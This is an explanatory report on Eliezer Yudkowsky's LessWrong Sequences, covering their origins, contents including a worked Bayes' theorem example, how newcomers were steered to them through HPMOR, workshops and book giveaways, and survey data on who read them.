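# The LessWrong Sequences as an introduction to AI risk: how they came to be used, what readers took from them, and how they have held up

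## The essays and why they were written

The Sequences are several hundred essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote as blog posts between 2006 and 2009. Most are about human reasoning, including what counts as evidence, why people hold on to mistaken beliefs, and how words mislead. Others cover evolution, physics, consciousness and ethics. Only a small share deal with artificial intelligence, but the Sequences became a common first reading for people who went on to work on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction.

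In 2006 Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, California. *Biases*, Bensinger's introduction to the collected essays, describes it as a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to study the theoretical requirements for smarter-than-human AI. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky expected an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at designing, and improves itself again. He coined the term "Friendly AI" for research on giving such a system preferences that match those of humans.

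He was also already writing about errors of judgment. In *cognitive biases*, a draft chapter for an academic anthology on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) reviewed the systematic mistakes that might distort people's thinking about disasters. "If the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake," he wrote. The draft is dated August 31, 2006, a little over two months before he began to blog. He contributed a second chapter to the same volume, on the dangers and promise of AI.

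### From blog to book

The group blog Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors, according to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* entry. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible.) The blog was about cognitive bias, the mistakes that people make in a consistent direction. It had some academic standing. nameandnature (2008), a reader with an online journal, introduced it to friends as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

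From August 2007 to May 2009, Yudkowsky posted daily. He suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster. On *overcoming bias*, a page of his website, he calls the experiment "a smashing success". In March 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog, and moved his old posts there as its first content. He published the last essay of the series that April.

According to the Alignment Forum's wiki, Yudkowsky had meant the posts as raw material for a book on rationality. The book took six more years. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, selected and reordered the posts, rewrote a few passages, and arranged them in twenty-six "sequences", or chapter-like groups, within six books. MIRI released it in March 2015 as a pay-what-you-want ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. LessWrong's staff later chose 50 posts as "Highlights", which they now recommend to newcomers as a day or two of reading.

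"The Sequences" can refer to collections of very different lengths. LessWrong's *New User's Guide* puts the original series at about 700 posts and the 2015 book at about 400, although the book's online table of contents lists only about 330 titles. Someone who followed the blog in 2008 read more than ten times as many essays as someone who stopped at the Highlights.

### What the essays were for

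In his first post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky wrote that he had learned what he knew of rationality while "wrestling with the challenge of Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can solve problems in any domain. Bensinger quotes that post in *Minds*, the introduction to the third book, and adds that part of Yudkowsky's goal was to work out which biases keep people from predicting and preparing for great upheavals. A footnote in the *New User's Guide*, written by a moderator, puts it more bluntly. It lists among Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" for founding LessWrong the hope that rationality would help people think about AI, at a time when most people found the idea of powerful and dangerous machines weird.

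Yudkowsky's essays on evolution are one example of a lesson in reasoning that came before an argument about AI. People who heard about the problem of Friendly AI tended to solve it on the spot by proposing an "amazingly simple utility function", one short formula for everything the machine should value. According to *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary of the fifth book, this habit is why Yudkowsky had to write the essays. They describe how evolution selects only for reproduction, yet produced creatures with many separate desires. A reader who has absorbed that example is less likely to think that human values fit into one formula.

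Describing the whole series as preparation for the AI argument oversimplifies its purpose. Yudkowsky's preface to the 2015 book does not mention AI. He writes there that he wanted to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems" and to pass on a way of thinking that schools do not teach. He regarded AI as one of those problems, so the two motives are compatible, but the claim that the lessons existed for the sake of AI comes mostly from people describing his work afterwards.

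The table of contents fits the broader purpose. In the online edition of Yudkowsky's *Rationality*, only one title contains "AI" ("Dreams of AI Design") and one other refers to the intelligence explosion. AI comes up more often than the titles suggest, because Yudkowsky often used machines to illustrate a point about people, but Bensinger describes the work as "a book about human rationality" that uses AI for simple illustrations. The six books are listed below. The counts are approximate and exclude Bensinger's introductions.

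| Book | Essays | Subjects of its groups, in reading order |
|---|---|---|
| *Map and Territory* | 45 | Cognitive bias; beliefs that predict nothing; evidence; explanations that explain nothing |
| *How to Actually Change Your Mind* | 80 | Convenient excuses; politics; rationalisation; self-deception; seeing afresh; group devotion and conformity; giving up a belief |
| *The Machine in the Ghost* | 50 | Evolution; minds and goals in general; words and concepts |
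| *Mere Reality* | 75 | Physical law and thought; explaining things by their parts; finding joy in the ordinary world; consciousness; quantum mechanics; the limits of scientific institutions |
| *Mere Goodness* | 35 | Failed theories of value; what a better theory would need; ethics in actual decisions |
| *Becoming Stronger* | 40 | Yudkowsky's own past errors; attempting very hard problems; building groups that practise rationality |

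The material closest to AI risk is in the third book's second group of essays, on goal-directed systems, and in parts of the fifth book. Someone reading in order goes through more than 130 essays before reaching any of it.

### Belief as probability

Most of the groups rely on an idea that Yudkowsky introduces early, that a belief is a probability and evidence should raise or lower it by a definite amount. Bayes' theorem gives that amount. Yudkowsky teaches the theorem in an online tutorial, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, and a shortened version of the tutorial closes the third book.

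Yudkowsky's main example is breast cancer screening. In it, 1% of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of those who do not. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Yudkowsky reports that most doctors answer between 70% and 80%, and that only about 15% get it right.

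Counting people makes the answer easy to see. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, but about 950 of them test positive too. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are real cases, and 80 divided by 1,030 is about 7.8%. In symbols:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

The vertical bar means "given". The 1% is the prior, the probability before the test, and the 7.8% is the posterior, the probability after it. Doctors who answer 80% have confused the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result. Yudkowsky adds that 46% of doctors solved the problem when researchers presented it as counts out of 10,000.

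How much a positive result raises the probability of cancer depends on the ratio between the two rates, 80% to 9.6%, or roughly 8 to 1. Yudkowsky shows this by changing the rates. If 80% of both sick and healthy women tested positive, a positive result would leave the probability at 1%. If only one healthy woman in a million tested positive, a positive result would raise it to 99.988%.

The same figures illustrate "Conservation of Expected Evidence", a concept that LessWrong's guide expects every participant to know. About 10.3% of the women test positive, and their probability rises to 7.8%. The other 89.7% test negative, and theirs falls to about 0.2%. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 1%, which is the prior. Nobody can expect, before looking, that the evidence will on balance favour one side, so it is an arithmetic mistake to count both a positive and a negative result as support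 for the diagnosis.

This mathematics is not in dispute, but it is harder to say where priors come from. In the tutorial, Yudkowsky first answers with jokes (scientists settle them by an annual vote, everyone else downloads them). His serious answer is that a prior is right or wrong like any other claim and can be checked against reality. That works for breast cancer, because epidemiologists have counted cases, but there is no such count for a forecast about machines that nobody has built. Bensinger holds that Bayesian reasoning applies even where "the data is scarce or equivocal". In one sense it does, since two people who agree on how strong the evidence is can use it to work out how far to change their estimates, but they can't use it to decide where to start. Evidence as strong as the positive mammogram would move someone from 10% to about 48%, but would move someone who began at one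 in a million only to about eight in a million.

### Style

The posts are short, and many are stories, with titles such as "The Parable of the Dagger", "Two Cult Koans" and "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps". In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky explained that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience". He said he could prove Bayes' rule with diagrams, but to make someone feel what it is like to use the rule, he needed a character who was using it. Bensinger calls the essays personal and irreverent, ranging from "lively textbook" to "riotous manifesto". Even the statistics tutorial begins by promising that the reader will soon be "one of us", and later describes a secret Bayesian Conspiracy that controls grants and tenure.

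Yudkowsky describes the material as "heavily interdependent" and once published a graph showing which posts presupposed which. A late essay can reach a surprising conclusion in a page or two because earlier posts have laid the groundwork, but this also makes it hard to judge alone. A reader who doubts the conclusion may have to go back through a dozen posts to find the faulty premise, and has little reason to do so if they enjoyed those posts.

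The *New User's Guide* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who already had a philosophy degree when he first read the essays and remembers being "shocked and excited by them". When he reread them, they seemed to him like a very well-written version of Philosophy 101. This is one man's memory, though he was agreeing with others who had told him the same. In 2014, Yudkowsky estimated that 60% of the content was standard, 25% was available elsewhere to someone who looked hard, and 15% was original. He thought the lively tone might have misled people into crediting him with more of the ideas. Newcomers read standard probability theory and Yudkowsky's personal opinions in the same confident voice, and had no easy way to tell them apart.

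### The 2015 preface

In the preface to *Rationality*, dated February 2015, Yudkowsky ranks five mistakes he made in writing the essays. The largest was failing to see that the difficult part of learning to think rationally is practising it, which led him to concentrate on theory. The second was choosing impressive, abstract problems as examples instead of everyday ones, which are easier to practise on. He also says he wrote too much about rational belief and too little about rational action, and organised the posts badly.

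The fifth mistake was contempt for ideas Yudkowsky thought stupid. He had tried to "speak plainly about the stupidity" of them, though he always discussed the idea first. In 2009 he was unsure whether the world needed people who openly scorned homeopathy, and in 2015 he still believed that ridicule wakes some people up. But he now worried more about communities in which "open mockery and contempt" is the normal response to low-status outsiders. He said he would write more courteously, and he credited his readers, especially Alexander, with not using his rhetoric as an excuse to bully.

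Bensinger's reordering partly corrected the fourth fault, and Yudkowsky pointed to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops, as an attempt to correct the first. The book still emphasised theory. In his introduction, Bensinger defends teaching people why good reasoning works. He cites a finding that accounting courses made people less likely to keep putting money into something because of what they had already spent, while years of work in finance did not.

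Yudkowsky had already admitted some of the faults he lists in the preface. In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, the closing essay of April 2009, he conceded that he had written more about belief than about getting things done, and that training and testing were missing. He also told readers not to get all their rationality from one author, since a science that draws its strength from a single person was, to his knowledge, "strictly an idiom of cults". The five faults in the preface all concern how he taught, and he does not withdraw any particular claim about psychology, physics, philosophy or AI.

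## How newcomers were sent to the essays

Yudkowsky had warned readers against relying on a single author, but in LessWrong's early years its regular users told newcomers to read his essays. Over the next decade, people also came to the essays through a Harry Potter fan fiction novel, workshops, and free books for winners of academic competitions. Other introductions to AI risk appeared later, and by about 2022 effective altruists were arguing over whether the essays were still the right place to start.

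### "Read the Sequences"

In January 2011 a user of the LessWrong wiki complained that they couldn't tell from its reading advice where to begin. The wiki described one group of essays as introductory, but also warned that "nothing else on Less Wrong will make much sense" to anyone who skipped two other groups.

Regulars disagreed about how much to demand of newcomers. *Attention Less Wrong*, an early appeal for an FAQ page, described the site as "extremely intimidating to newcomers". One commenter asked why a cognitive psychologist who wanted to explain a new bias should first have to read about quantum mechanics or Yudkowsky's intellectual coming of age. The commenter preferred a short summary of the site's positions, with links to the essays behind each. A more recent arrival, who had evidently come for something other than AI, wrote that the regulars' constant references to AI and Friendly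 AI had been the most confusing thing about the site and were still puzzling.

The length of the Sequences was the other obstacle. *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns* (2011) announced that one old essay would be reposted each day in the original order, with a new discussion thread, to recreate the feel of following a blog. At that pace, the 700 or so posts would take almost two years. *PSA*, a later post, describes a week its author spent with the LessWrong team while they talked to fairly new users. Many of these users vaguely intended to read the Sequences but were put off by the length and believed they had to go in order. *PSA* also reports a poll of eight people who had read the essays, seven of whom said the essays work out of order.

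That conflicts with Yudkowsky's description of the material as heavily interdependent. Eight people who have finished the essays may not remember which earlier posts they needed to understand the later ones, so their answers are weak evidence about what a beginner can follow.

### The Harry Potter novel

According to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky published the first chapter of his free online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) on February 28, 2010. He published the last in March 2015. In the novel, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives in the world of magic with a scientific education. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words.

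Yudkowsky signed his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* "Less Wrong". On its *More Info* page, he explains that the name comes from the website and tells readers who want to know everything Harry knows to "read the Sequences", starting with the group on changing one's mind. He also says that the hero of what he calls rationalist fiction should succeed by thinking in ways readers could adopt, so readers who admired Harry's thinking had a reason to look up its source. Volunteers translated at least part of the novel into fifteen languages.

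Yudkowsky also used the notes that accompanied new chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to promote his other projects. In *Progress Report*, he advertised possible workshops in London and near San Francisco and invited potential major donors to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to email him. The novel's entry on Fanlore, a wiki about fan fiction, notes that he also promoted the Singularity Institute there, along with "nutritionally-complete meal-replacement muffins". In another note, he credited chapters 86 and 87 to his employer, which had authorised time for them. His employer was the institute, so an organisation set up to study AI was in effect paying for part of the novel.

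The novel also helps explain why the book of the Sequences took six years. Yudkowsky had spent months drafting a book on rationality, but test readers found it unexciting. He suspected his energy had gone into the first 63 chapters of HPMOR, which he was writing in his time off.

Some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's allies thought his novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, was a poor use of his time. Scott Alexander recalls gently telling him so when Yudkowsky was "approximately the only person" working full-time on AI risk, in a passage from his blog Astral Codex Ten that Scene Wiki reproduces on its page about the novel. Alexander now thinks he was completely wrong, and points to the novel's hundreds of thousands of readers and admiring reviews in the press. A large readership is good evidence that people enjoyed the novel, but it doesn't show how many went on to read the essays or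 work on AI.

### Workshops

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of the difficulty of talking to people about AI. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at his institute since 2008, volunteered to find a way around this. That summer there was a week-long "minicamp" and then a boot camp from mid-June into August. Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR the next year. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry, it had received over $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects, and over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

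Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on the distant future, recommended giving CFAR $150,000 in the fund's *April 2019* report. He thought CFAR's workshops had spread shared standards of good argument, made some participants better at their work, and turned passive followers into people with close friends in the field. He compared the workshops' effect on standards of argument to that of the Sequences. The early arguments for AI risk sounded "weird", he wrote, and were hard to test by experiment, so they needed an audience with practice in judging such arguments.

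Habryka's explanation assumes that the audience learned to judge such arguments, not just to tolerate them. An outsider could say that the same workshops got people used to accepting conclusions without experimental support. Habryka also disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, where he worked.

He also had doubts about CFAR's future. All the founding staff and many other early employees had left, and he thought the remaining staff cared more about personal productivity than about forming true beliefs. He was more hopeful about workshops for programmers that CFAR ran with MIRI, because these could focus almost entirely on forming true beliefs.

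### Free books for olympiad winners

Supporters of HPMOR began promoting it to gifted young people while Yudkowsky was still writing it. He reported in *Author's Notes Ch. 94* (2013) that "certain parties" were distributing free paperbacks of the first 17 chapters at places including Stuyvesant High School in New York, the MIT campus and Facebook's offices. He asked for testimonials from academics and from contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics competition for school students. The note also gave the dates of three CFAR workshops.

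In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of the novel to winners of that olympiad and of the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. A private donor paid for the project before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, reached a decision. One critic objected that nothing showed the books would bring winners into effective altruism more cheaply than other methods, and that a fund devoted to effectiveness should demand such evidence. A defender replied that the priority was to help the winners think better, and to think about the long-term future at all, and that none of the other proposed books did this well. The defender gave no evidence that the novel would achieve this different goal.

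A separate and larger effort in Russia used crowdfunding to pay for about 21,000 printed sets of the novel HPMOR. Samin (2025) reported in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that by January 2025 the organisers had contact details for 1,500 current and former students who had won olympiads and received a copy, in some cases along with one or two books on catastrophic risk. More than 60 were medallists at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. The only follow-up had been an email about a fellowship to some who were still at school, and a couple of them became fellows.

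Two mathematics medallists commented on Samin's post. One had come to AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier and found the plan "extremely reasonable", while the other saw no value in giving the novel to potential researchers. Another commenter claimed that the novel had led nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety to the field, but called this anecdotal. Contacting the 1,500 winners would be one way to check, but the title of Samin's post indicates that nobody had taken on the job.

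### The guide for new users

LessWrong's moderators still send newcomers to the essays. In the *New User's Guide*, the lead moderator compares them to calculus at a mathematics conference, which other participants will assume everyone knows. He strongly encourages new users to read them, and recommends the 50 Highlights, Alexander's collected essays and HPMOR as other starting points. New users have a reason to follow this advice, because moderators review each new user's first post or comment. They look for an understanding of "rationality fundamentals", the kind of thing the Sequences cover, and may reject a submission and point its author to existing material.

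They set a higher standard for posts about AI, since AI is now what brings many people to the site. In the early days, a newcomer in *Attention Less Wrong* couldn't understand why a site about rationality kept mentioning AI. Now people who come to talk about AI are told to study rationality first. One commenter on the guide found this confusing too, since most of the posts a new user will see are about AI.

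### The alternatives

For several years there was little else to recommend. Habryka wrote in 2019 that people had only recently been able to work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and also have funding, status and a stable social life. While so few people could make a living in the field, hardly anyone had the time or incentive to write a textbook or run a course. Effective altruism had a similar gap. When a newcomer asked in *Is there a good place to find the what we know* whether the movement had its own version of the Sequences, someone replied that it did not, and suggested a book by the philosopher Will MacAskill and a list of urgent problems from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

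Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the danger in a single academic book. The blog Wait But Why offered a long popular explanation of similar ideas, and 80,000 Hours began steering people toward jobs in the field. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course built on assigned readings and group discussion, came later, as did fellowships in which beginners do research under a mentor. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Not all of these were independent of the older circle, since Yudkowsky co-wrote the 2025 book and Bostrom was an adviser to MIRI. But newcomers could now learn the argument about AI without reading hundreds of essays on belief, physics and ethics.

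*If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training*, a blogger's reading list from April 2026, recommends readings on careful thinking but leaves out the Sequences. The blogger assumes that new researchers will read certain classics, including excerpts from Bostrom and "A List of Lethalities", which Yudkowsky posted long after the Sequences. The blogger complains that "epistemic hygiene", the practice of keeping one's beliefs in good order, is "painfully lacking" from existing lists, and proposes Carl Sagan, Richard Feynman, Philip Tetlock's work on expert forecasts, or the 1974 paper on biases by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

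The blogger chose the additions by personal taste and deliberately favoured works from outside the AI safety community, so it is not surprising that the Sequences are not among them. The complaint is more informative because, if it is accurate, current lists include conclusions about AI but leave out the training in reasoning that Yudkowsky thought people needed first.

### The dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

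"Read The Sequences", a post from about 2022 (judging by EA Forum's *LessWrong for EA* topic page), discussed the value of that training. It said that people who had joined effective altruism through university groups were too quick to dismiss the writing of rationalists, the community that had grown up around the essays, as weird or unimportant.

The post recommended the essays mostly as help with everyday reasoning. The author had once led an introductory course, and when participants raised unfamiliar objections, a convincing answer came to mind at once. The author had learned from the essays on rationalisation to distrust that experience. The post discussed AI mainly through an estimate by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that only about 50 people in the world could make a case for working on alignment that he wouldn't consider clearly flawed. The author suggested that many more people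 could repeat the arguments than could produce them, and that the essay "Cached Thoughts" helps readers notice when they are only repeating.

A critic replied that the Sequences deliver a "somewhat packaged worldview", and suggested about a dozen other books, including *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, *Superforecasting* and a textbook on probability. A defender of the essays said those books covered less than half of the same material and left out evolution, AI risk, decision theory and the nature of value. The critic doubted that the Sequences were the best introduction to any of those topics. The defender still considered them "by far the best large thing to read" for someone starting in alignment, because nothing else was "textbook shaped". The defender added that conversations with people who had arrived in the past five years consisted mostly of summarising the essays to them.

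Another participant looked through the list of sequences, found none about AI risk, and recommended newer work instead, including Joe Carlsmith's report, Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* and an article by Ajeya Cotra. The defender said the essays were mainly meant to convey the ideas behind the case for AI risk, and that every second or third essay in the latter half is quite directly about alignment. The defender named eight such essays, including "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" and "Value is Fragile".

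The two sides do contradict each other about how much the essays discuss AI, and both seem to be wrong. AI comes up more often than the titles suggest. But the defender's figure of one essay in every two or three would mean that between 55 and 80 essays in the second half of the 2015 book discuss AI, and nearly half of the pages there belong to *Mere Reality*, which is mostly about physics and consciousness. The figure is believable only if it includes essays that use a machine to illustrate some other point.

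A collection can be the best single thing to read without being the best source on any of its topics, just as a general textbook can, so the objection that better sources exist is mostly irrelevant. A beginner needs to know whether the essays are a better use of time than a dozen separate books. Replying to the critic, the post's author reported that the essays had been more useful per hour than the works they drew on, though several of the author's well-read friends had found little new in them.

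Ngo, Carlsmith and Cotra set out the case for AI risk, and a reader who wants to know why anyone thinks AI is dangerous will find out much faster from them than from the essays. But recommending them doesn't answer the claim that the essays teach the reasoning behind the case. People who defend the essays on this ground worry about what a reader can do after learning the case. One commenter complained that most of the newer introductions give readers "very little opportunity to test or build on their beliefs", but made an exception for Ngo. The complaint is also hard to apply to Carlsmith, who divides his argument into premises and puts a probability on each, so that a reader can reject one and see what happens to the conclusion.

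The disagreement depends mainly on whether people who have read the essays reason better about AI than people who have read only the newer introductions, and nobody in the thread offered a way to test that. The defender's conversations with newcomers don't test it, because anyone who learned the subject from the Sequences will tend to explain it in the essays' terms and will notice when others don't share them. Quadratic Reciprocity, who apparently wrote the original post, later said that it "got some flak" and wasn't sure it had led any additional effective altruists to seriously consider the essays.

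## What surveys show about who read them

Two sets of surveys give some idea of who has read the Sequences. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked a few hundred people whose careers it thought promising, many of them in AI safety, what had influenced them. LessWrong users also run an irregular census of the site, in which they ask respondents directly how much of the Sequences they have read, though most respondents do not work on AI.

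### Who Open Philanthropy asked

Eli Rose, a program associate at Open Philanthropy, ran the 2020 survey with Claire Zabel, who led its grants in that area. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, they wanted to know which organisations, writings and groups had drawn people into "longtermist" work (work chosen for its effect on the distant future) and made them better at it. Most respondents worked or planned to work on risks from advanced AI, on preventing biological catastrophes, or on building effective altruism and related communities. The published rankings combine all these respondents, so they do not describe people in AI safety alone.

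Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in each field to recommend others whose careers looked valuable and who had mostly come to notice since mid-2017; people could not volunteer. As a rough standard, recommenders were to name someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person from being shut out of the field. Rose and Zabel invited 242 people and offered each $200. Of these, 217 (about 90%) completed the questionnaire, which probably took three hours.

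Few people refused, so the answers should represent the invited group well. But Open Philanthropy looked for people who already knew effective altruist or related ideas, or who were close enough to the community that such personal questions would not seem strange. A machine learning researcher who took up safety work without meeting either community would probably not have received the email. Some of the advisers also worked at organisations that appeared in the questionnaire. Both facts make the sample more likely to include readers of Yudkowsky than a sample of everyone working on AI risk would be.

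### Four measures of influence

Rose and Zabel first asked respondents open questions about their lives since the age of 11, and only later showed them a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups connected with effective altruism. They calculated four measures of influence from the answers.

| Measure | What respondents did | What Open Philanthropy counted |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Named the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, with no list to choose from | An item's share of all 867 answers |
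| Free-text mentions | Wrote about anything that had been important to them | The share of respondents who mentioned an item |
| Impact points | Rated each of the 34 items from "hindered a lot" to "helped a lot" | An item's share of all points, with 1, 3 or 10 points for help and the same subtracted for harm |
| Top influences | Picked up to three items, mainly from the 34 | An item's share of all picks |

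The measures would disagree even if everyone remembered everything that had helped them. Suppose ten people say that a book helped them a lot and a hundred say that a website helped slightly. Both get 100 impact points. Far more people would name the book as a top influence, because few would use one of their three picks on something that had helped slightly. The website would get ten times as many free-text mentions.

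Seeing the list changed the rankings a lot. Local and student effective altruism groups came first, or tied for first, when people answered from memory, but fourth or seventh when they saw the list. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th place to first or second. It told readers to mostly ignore its own rank because respondents may have been crediting it for funding other items on the list, and because it could see who had written each answer.

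Rose looked closely at 50 of the respondents. About a fifth had named an organisation, work or group among the most important things in their lives, then put a different one above it once they saw the list. Rose suspected that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer whether they like it instead. But the list may also have reminded people of things that really had helped, so it isn't obvious which answers are better.

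Small numbers made the results noisy. CFAR, the workshop organisation, came fourth even though fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named it as a top factor. Open Philanthropy also calculated a weighted version of each measure, which counted people more if its advisers considered their careers more valuable. OpenAI did much better on the weighted measures, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. The weights were guesses, and people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher ones. But leaving out the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights made little difference to the main results.

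Rose recommended giving the four measures about equal weight. On that basis, seven items did well on most measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI formed a second tier, ranking near the top on some measures and much lower on others.

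This is good evidence that Yudkowsky's writing mattered to the people surveyed. His work did well whether or not respondents saw a list, and they were told to credit LessWrong separately. It is weaker evidence about the Sequences because the ranking combines everything he wrote, so someone who loved HPMOR but never read the Sequences could have added to his score.

Yudkowsky was one of the authors who most influenced the respondents, but they mostly credited their careers to something other than reading. Even the highest-ranked item received no more than 10% of the impact points. Books, blogs and other writings together received 20–30% of the credit, depending on the measure, while organisations received 60–70%. Rose could include conversations and other direct dealings with particular people only for the top factors, where they received about 30% and the share for writings fell to about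 15%.

### How people first heard of the ideas

A book can shape someone's career without being the first thing they read on the subject, so Rose also read the respondents' accounts of how they first came across effective altruism or "adjacent" ideas (most often rationality or Bostrom's work on existential risk) and sorted the accounts by source. The most common source was a friend, partner or relative.

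Open Philanthropy reports that another person played some part in 36% of first encounters and a central part in roughly a quarter. Personal contact led the list, so neither LessWrong nor HPMOR can have introduced a larger share. The sorting rules, if anything, favoured written sources. When a friend merely suggested HPMOR and the respondent then read all of it and spent a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. A friend's recommendation of the Sequences did not count as personal contact either.

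Rose compared these answers with the 2020 EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which was open to anyone in the movement and had about ten times as many respondents. Personal contact was the most common route in that survey too, but a somewhat larger share of Open Philanthropy's respondents had come through LessWrong and HPMOR. Those routes may produce more people who go on to work that Open Philanthropy values. The difference may owe more, though, to how respondents were selected, because the advisers who drew up the invitations included people involved in building the rationality community and could only recommend people they knew.

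Respondents to the two surveys had also become involved at different times. Half of Open Philanthropy's respondents had heard of the ideas by 2015, and the median age at which respondents first heard of them was 20. About 2% of them mentioned podcasts, compared with 7% of people in the EA Survey and 3% of those in the EA Survey who had become involved before 2017. The share mentioning podcasts rose sharply in 2020, mostly because of the writer Sam Harris's podcast, on which he interviewed Will MacAskill that year. If a single podcast can change how people arrive within a year, then how people arrived around 2015 is a poor guide to how others arrived later.

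Some respondents had found the rationalist community through LessWrong and the effective altruist community separately, and only later learned that the two were connected. Rose counted 13 people who had come across two sets of ideas independently in this way, often these two, and thought the true number was much higher because nobody had asked about it.

### Negative reactions

Rose and Zabel also asked how respondents felt about each of the 34 items, and encouraged them to criticise items based on gut feeling. For each item, Rose calculated the share of people with positive feelings among those who had expressed a positive or negative feeling. Many items scored 100%. The 10 items that Rose classified as rationalist or close to it scored lower on average, and respondents were also more likely to say that these had hindered them.

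Open Philanthropy did not publish scores for individual items, so the result can't be attributed to the Sequences. Some rationalist organisations and writings scored highly, and one low score may have been due to chance, because few people had expressed any feeling about that item. The lowest score, 17%, went to an item Rose had not classified as rationalist. Harm was much rarer than dislike. For all but a few of the 34 items, negative ratings made up less than 10% of the impact points.

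Even so, the pattern fits the complaint in "Read The Sequences" that university recruits dismissed rationalist writing as weird. Even among people who had stayed, the same ideas could be a major influence on some and unpleasant to others. Yudkowsky's works were in the top tier and CFAR and LessWrong in the second, although rationalist items in general drew more dislike.

The survey cannot show how many people the writing drove away, because its data is, in Rose's words, "primarily data about success stories". Someone who opened the essays, disliked the tone and went into another field had no reason to be on an adviser's list, though someone who was partly put off but joined anyway might have been. The negative reactions in the survey therefore come from the people least likely to have been badly put off, and sending newcomers to the essays could do more harm than the survey suggests.

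### LessWrong's census

Scott Alexander ran the first LessWrong survey in 2009, with 166 respondents. Participation peaked at 3,083 in 2016 and fell to 61 in 2020. A user called Screwtape, who works on improving rationalist meetups worldwide, has organised the survey since 2022. Screwtape asks respondents about their age, occupation and opinions, including on subjects far from AI such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and sets a few small reasoning tests.

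The first of these censuses, which Screwtape wrote up in *2022 Survey Results*, had 186 respondents. The table compares it with the next two. Some percentages combine several published answers.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Found LessWrong through HPMOR | 28.8% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Found it through Scott Alexander's blog | 9.0% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 39.7% | 38.2% | 41.1% |
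| Had read about half or more | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Had read none | 10.3% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| Worked or studied in AI | 18.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |

HPMOR was the most common route to LessWrong in all three years, so at least some of the novel's readers went on to the website where the essays are. The route was more common among people who had arrived long ago. In 2023, 21.5% of those with five years or less in the community had come through HPMOR, compared with about 38% of everyone else, by subtraction. Of the 42 people in the 2024 census who answered the question and had been around for a year or less, nine had come through Alexander's blog and eight through the novel. Those numbers are too small to rank the two, but it is surprising that a serial novel that ended in 2015 was still bringing in new people nine years later.

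Effective altruism supplied many recruits to AI safety, but only 4.0% of respondents in 2023 and 5.0% in 2024 had come to LessWrong from an effective altruist website.

The share who had read nearly all the Sequences barely changed in three years. More than half of the 2023 respondents had been in the community for five years or less, so the high figure does not come only from people who followed the original blog. But respondents could have taken "all" to mean either the 2015 book, with about 330 essays, or the original series, which was roughly twice as long, and nobody checked their answers.

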